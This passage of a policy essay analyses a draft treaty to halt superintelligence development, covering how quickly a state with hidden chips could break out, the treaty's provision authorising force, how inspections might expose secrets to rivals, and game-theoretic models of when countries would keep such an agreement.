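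Better algorithms shorten these times. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year.

| Hidden chips | Today's algorithms | After one year of progress | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40 years | 13 years | 4.4 years | 18 months |
| 10,000 | 4 years | 16 months | 161 days | 54 days |
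| 100,000 | 145 days | 48 days | 16 days | 5 days |

Because of this progress, a cheat with 10,000 chips would finish sooner if it delayed its training run. If it waited 16 months for better algorithms, the run would take only 11 months, and it would finish in about two and a quarter years instead of four. For most of that time, inspectors would have no forbidden training run to detect, only a store of undeclared chips.

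The other parties need part of the breakout time to respond. Suppose they take 30 days to confirm a report and 60 more to stop the violator, by pressure or by force. With 100,000 chips and today's algorithms, the run would take 145 days, which leaves inspectors 55 days to notice it. After a year of algorithmic progress, the run would take only 48 days, less than the 90 days needed to respond, so inspectors would have to find the chips before it began.

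Verification may be better judged by how many chips inspectors can safely miss. If detection takes up to 90 days and the response another 90, any hidden stock must be too small to finish the training run in 180 days. The limit is now about 80,000 chips, but it would fall to 27,000 after one year of algorithmic progress, 9,000 after two and 3,000 after three. Inspectors could probably find a cluster of 80,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are no longer confident that they could find one of 3,000. This is their main reason for banning research on algorithms. Without such a ban, inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters until they were looking for ordinary consumer computers.

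Progress may also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7.2, according to the same 2024 research. A secret discovery of that size would reduce the 145 days to about 20.

These times could be too short or too long. A real project would also need experiments, and some of its runs would fail, so it would take longer than the arithmetic suggests. But newer chips are faster than the H100, and a government that had kept a copy of an existing frontier model could improve that instead of starting again. Nobody knows whether 5×10²⁶ operations would produce anything decisive. MIRI's limit is 500 times lower, which leaves a large margin for such errors. A cluster of 100,000 chips would exceed that limit in about seven hours, but failing to declare the cluster would already violate the draft.

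### Authorising force in a treaty

If inspectors found a violation, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council could then demand more monitoring, require the government to give up chips or call for sanctions. If these measures failed, Article XII of the draft would allow "Protective Actions", including sabotaging a project by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force, much as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023.

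The article attaches conditions to the use of force. A state must have credible evidence that someone is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the agreement. Its response must be necessary and proportionate, and it must try milder measures first except in emergencies. It must publish what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these conditions, and the Executive Council reviews each action. States outside the agreement, including any that have withdrawn, are also subject to Protective Actions.

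Scher and colleagues accept that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar treaties often do. They prefer to state it because they think the agreement depends on that threat, especially when a government does not believe superintelligence is dangerous. A builder that knows exactly how other states will respond is less likely to gamble that nobody will act. Written rules can also restrict the use of force, whereas a state that attacks under an unwritten understanding can choose its own excuse.

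The obvious objection is that Article XII gives legal cover to the strikes the agreement is meant to prevent. The draft strengthens this objection by letting a single state decide for itself that the evidence is credible and by setting no deadline for the review. The United States and China could each block a finding against itself, because the Council acts only by consensus. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model with 2×10²⁴ operations, fewer than DeepSeek used in 2024, could therefore give another state grounds to bomb it.

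The promise not to retaliate could do harm if leaders believed it. If it persuaded them that bombing would raise the chance of a major war by only 5 percentage points instead of 15, the threshold for bombing would fall from 30 to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example. Inspectors would then have to catch 89 per cent of violations to prevent a strike, instead of 57 per cent.

A nuclear power probably would not believe a promise under Article XII not to retaliate against a Protective Action. The target would either have already broken the agreement, and so could hardly be trusted to keep this promise, or would think the accusation false and see the attack as aggression. Article XII would therefore change the risk of retaliation between the United States and China very little. It would matter more for weaker states, which the two countries could threaten together with less fear of the consequences.

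It would also have limited legal force, because the UN Charter prevails over any conflicting treaty and still protects states that never signed that treaty. The draft cites the right of self-defence against armed attack in Article 51, but a training run is not an armed attack.

Requiring an independent finding before anyone used force would answer much of the objection, but it would cause delay. The finding might take weeks, and the whole run would take only 48 days with 100,000 hidden chips and a year of better algorithms. If the finding needed the Council's consent, the United States and China could also each veto action against itself. The draft lets states act alone, which is understandable given its prediction of how fast a violation would become dangerous, but this makes the quality of the inspections even more important.

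### What inspections would reveal

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in RAND's 2025 collection that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" because its military and civilian uses are closely integrated and often look identical. An inspector cannot check the military part without also seeing much of the civilian economy, so monitoring good enough to reassure a rival would expose both military and commercial secrets.

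Some of those secrets would help an attacker. Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that many deals fail because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance would also weaken the inspected state's security. Iraq's experience shows the worry is reasonable. In 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. A few weeks before those reports, American and British aircraft had bombed some of the services' buildings.

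The locations of large data centres are hardly secret, so declaring them would give little help to a country planning to bomb them. A saboteur would learn more from verification, such as how the network is laid out, who maintains it and which repairs take longest. A thief would want the code and the model. MIRI's draft treaty would expose much of this information. Developers of medium-sized models would have to show all their training code and data to the treaty's technical staff. Those staff could not remove data from the site, but they also could not withhold from the American and Chinese governments any information they received, and those are the two governments most likely to attack each other.

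The draft would also make attacks easier by gathering chips into fewer places. Scher and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because other states could disable the chips more quickly if their owner broke the agreement. But those states could act just as easily on a false accusation. In the earlier example of dispersal, spreading a project over ten sites removed the reason to strike it, and gathering the chips into one site would restore that reason. The draft also allows features that let outsiders switch chips off remotely. These too would make it easier to act on a false accusation, and a hacker might learn to use them.

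Inspections can defeat their own purpose if they also help a rival plan an attack. Suppose inspections catch 60 per cent of violations, and the rival initially sees an even chance that the inspected state is cheating. A clean report lowers that estimate to about 29 per cent, just below the 30 per cent at which bombing becomes worthwhile. But if what the inspectors learned also raises the chance that bombing would work from 50 to 70 per cent, that threshold falls to 21 per cent. The rival then has reason to attack even though it believes the inspected state is probably honest. To prevent this, the inspections would have to catch at least 73 per cent of violations.

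Inspectors who report only whether a site complies, and meters placed outside the building, would reveal less, so both are worth developing even though they are far from ready. States could also vary the checks by site, as the draft permits, and allow fewer foreign visitors at military data centres, but a rival would then worry most about those centres because it could see the least there.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a narrower form of control that would avoid much of the problem. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would make military systems recognisably different from civilian ones, for example by using separate hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to avoid exclusion from valuable markets. These differences could help inspectors count military systems without searching every office. They would be less useful to a government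 that feared a commercial laboratory's general-purpose model, which could be dangerous without any military label.

### When an agreement would hold

Even a well-designed agreement lasts only while each side prefers keeping it to breaking it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models when two countries would have that preference. Each country chooses steady or accelerated development, and accelerating means giving less attention to safety. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff A, and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the steady country still has a chance x, less than one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss c from the greater risk of accidents, misuse or war.

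A country that accelerates alone increases its expected reward by (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this increase is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less than c, each does best by copying the other. The table shows one country's result in each case when A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, so that the increase from accelerating alone is 12.

| Shared loss from accelerating (c) | Neither accelerates | Only this country accelerates | Only the rival accelerates | Both accelerate |
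|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70 | 77 | 53 | 65 |
| 20 | 70 | 62 | 38 | 50 |

In the bottom row, each country would keep an agreement as long as it put the chance that its rival was accelerating below 40 per cent. Verification could provide that confidence. In the top row, verification would not be enough, because a country would accelerate even if it were certain that its rival was complying. The agreement would also need a penalty for cheating or a reward for complying worth more than 7. MIRI's draft offers one such reward by allowing only members to buy AI chips.

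Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Each can now threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. Suppose c is 5. In a round without AGI, each country earns 2 if both are steady and 1 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, keeping the agreement is worth 88 and breaking it 78. If the chance is 50 per cent, keeping it is worth 72 and breaking it 73.5, because there is too little time left for the punishment to matter. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain while AGI seems some way off.

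The threat works only if the other country notices the cheating. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, a country that could accelerate undetected until the end would get a payoff of 113, compared with 88 for complying.

Root is less hopeful about repetition. In his models, repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of striking first all worsen the rivalry between the United States and China, while the dangers the two countries share could lead them to cooperate. Unlike Root's models, Abraham and colleagues' model lets countries race but not attack each other. A real agreement would have to discourage both racing and attacks, and a government that could destroy its rival's project might not settle for the slower punishment of speeding up its own.

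Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries stand to gain and lose the same amounts and see the risks in the same way. They acknowledge that the United States may care more about building the best models and China more about using them widely. If so, China would lose less from a limit on training. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, so Washington would probably need either a larger reward than Beijing or a greater fear of what its own companies were building.
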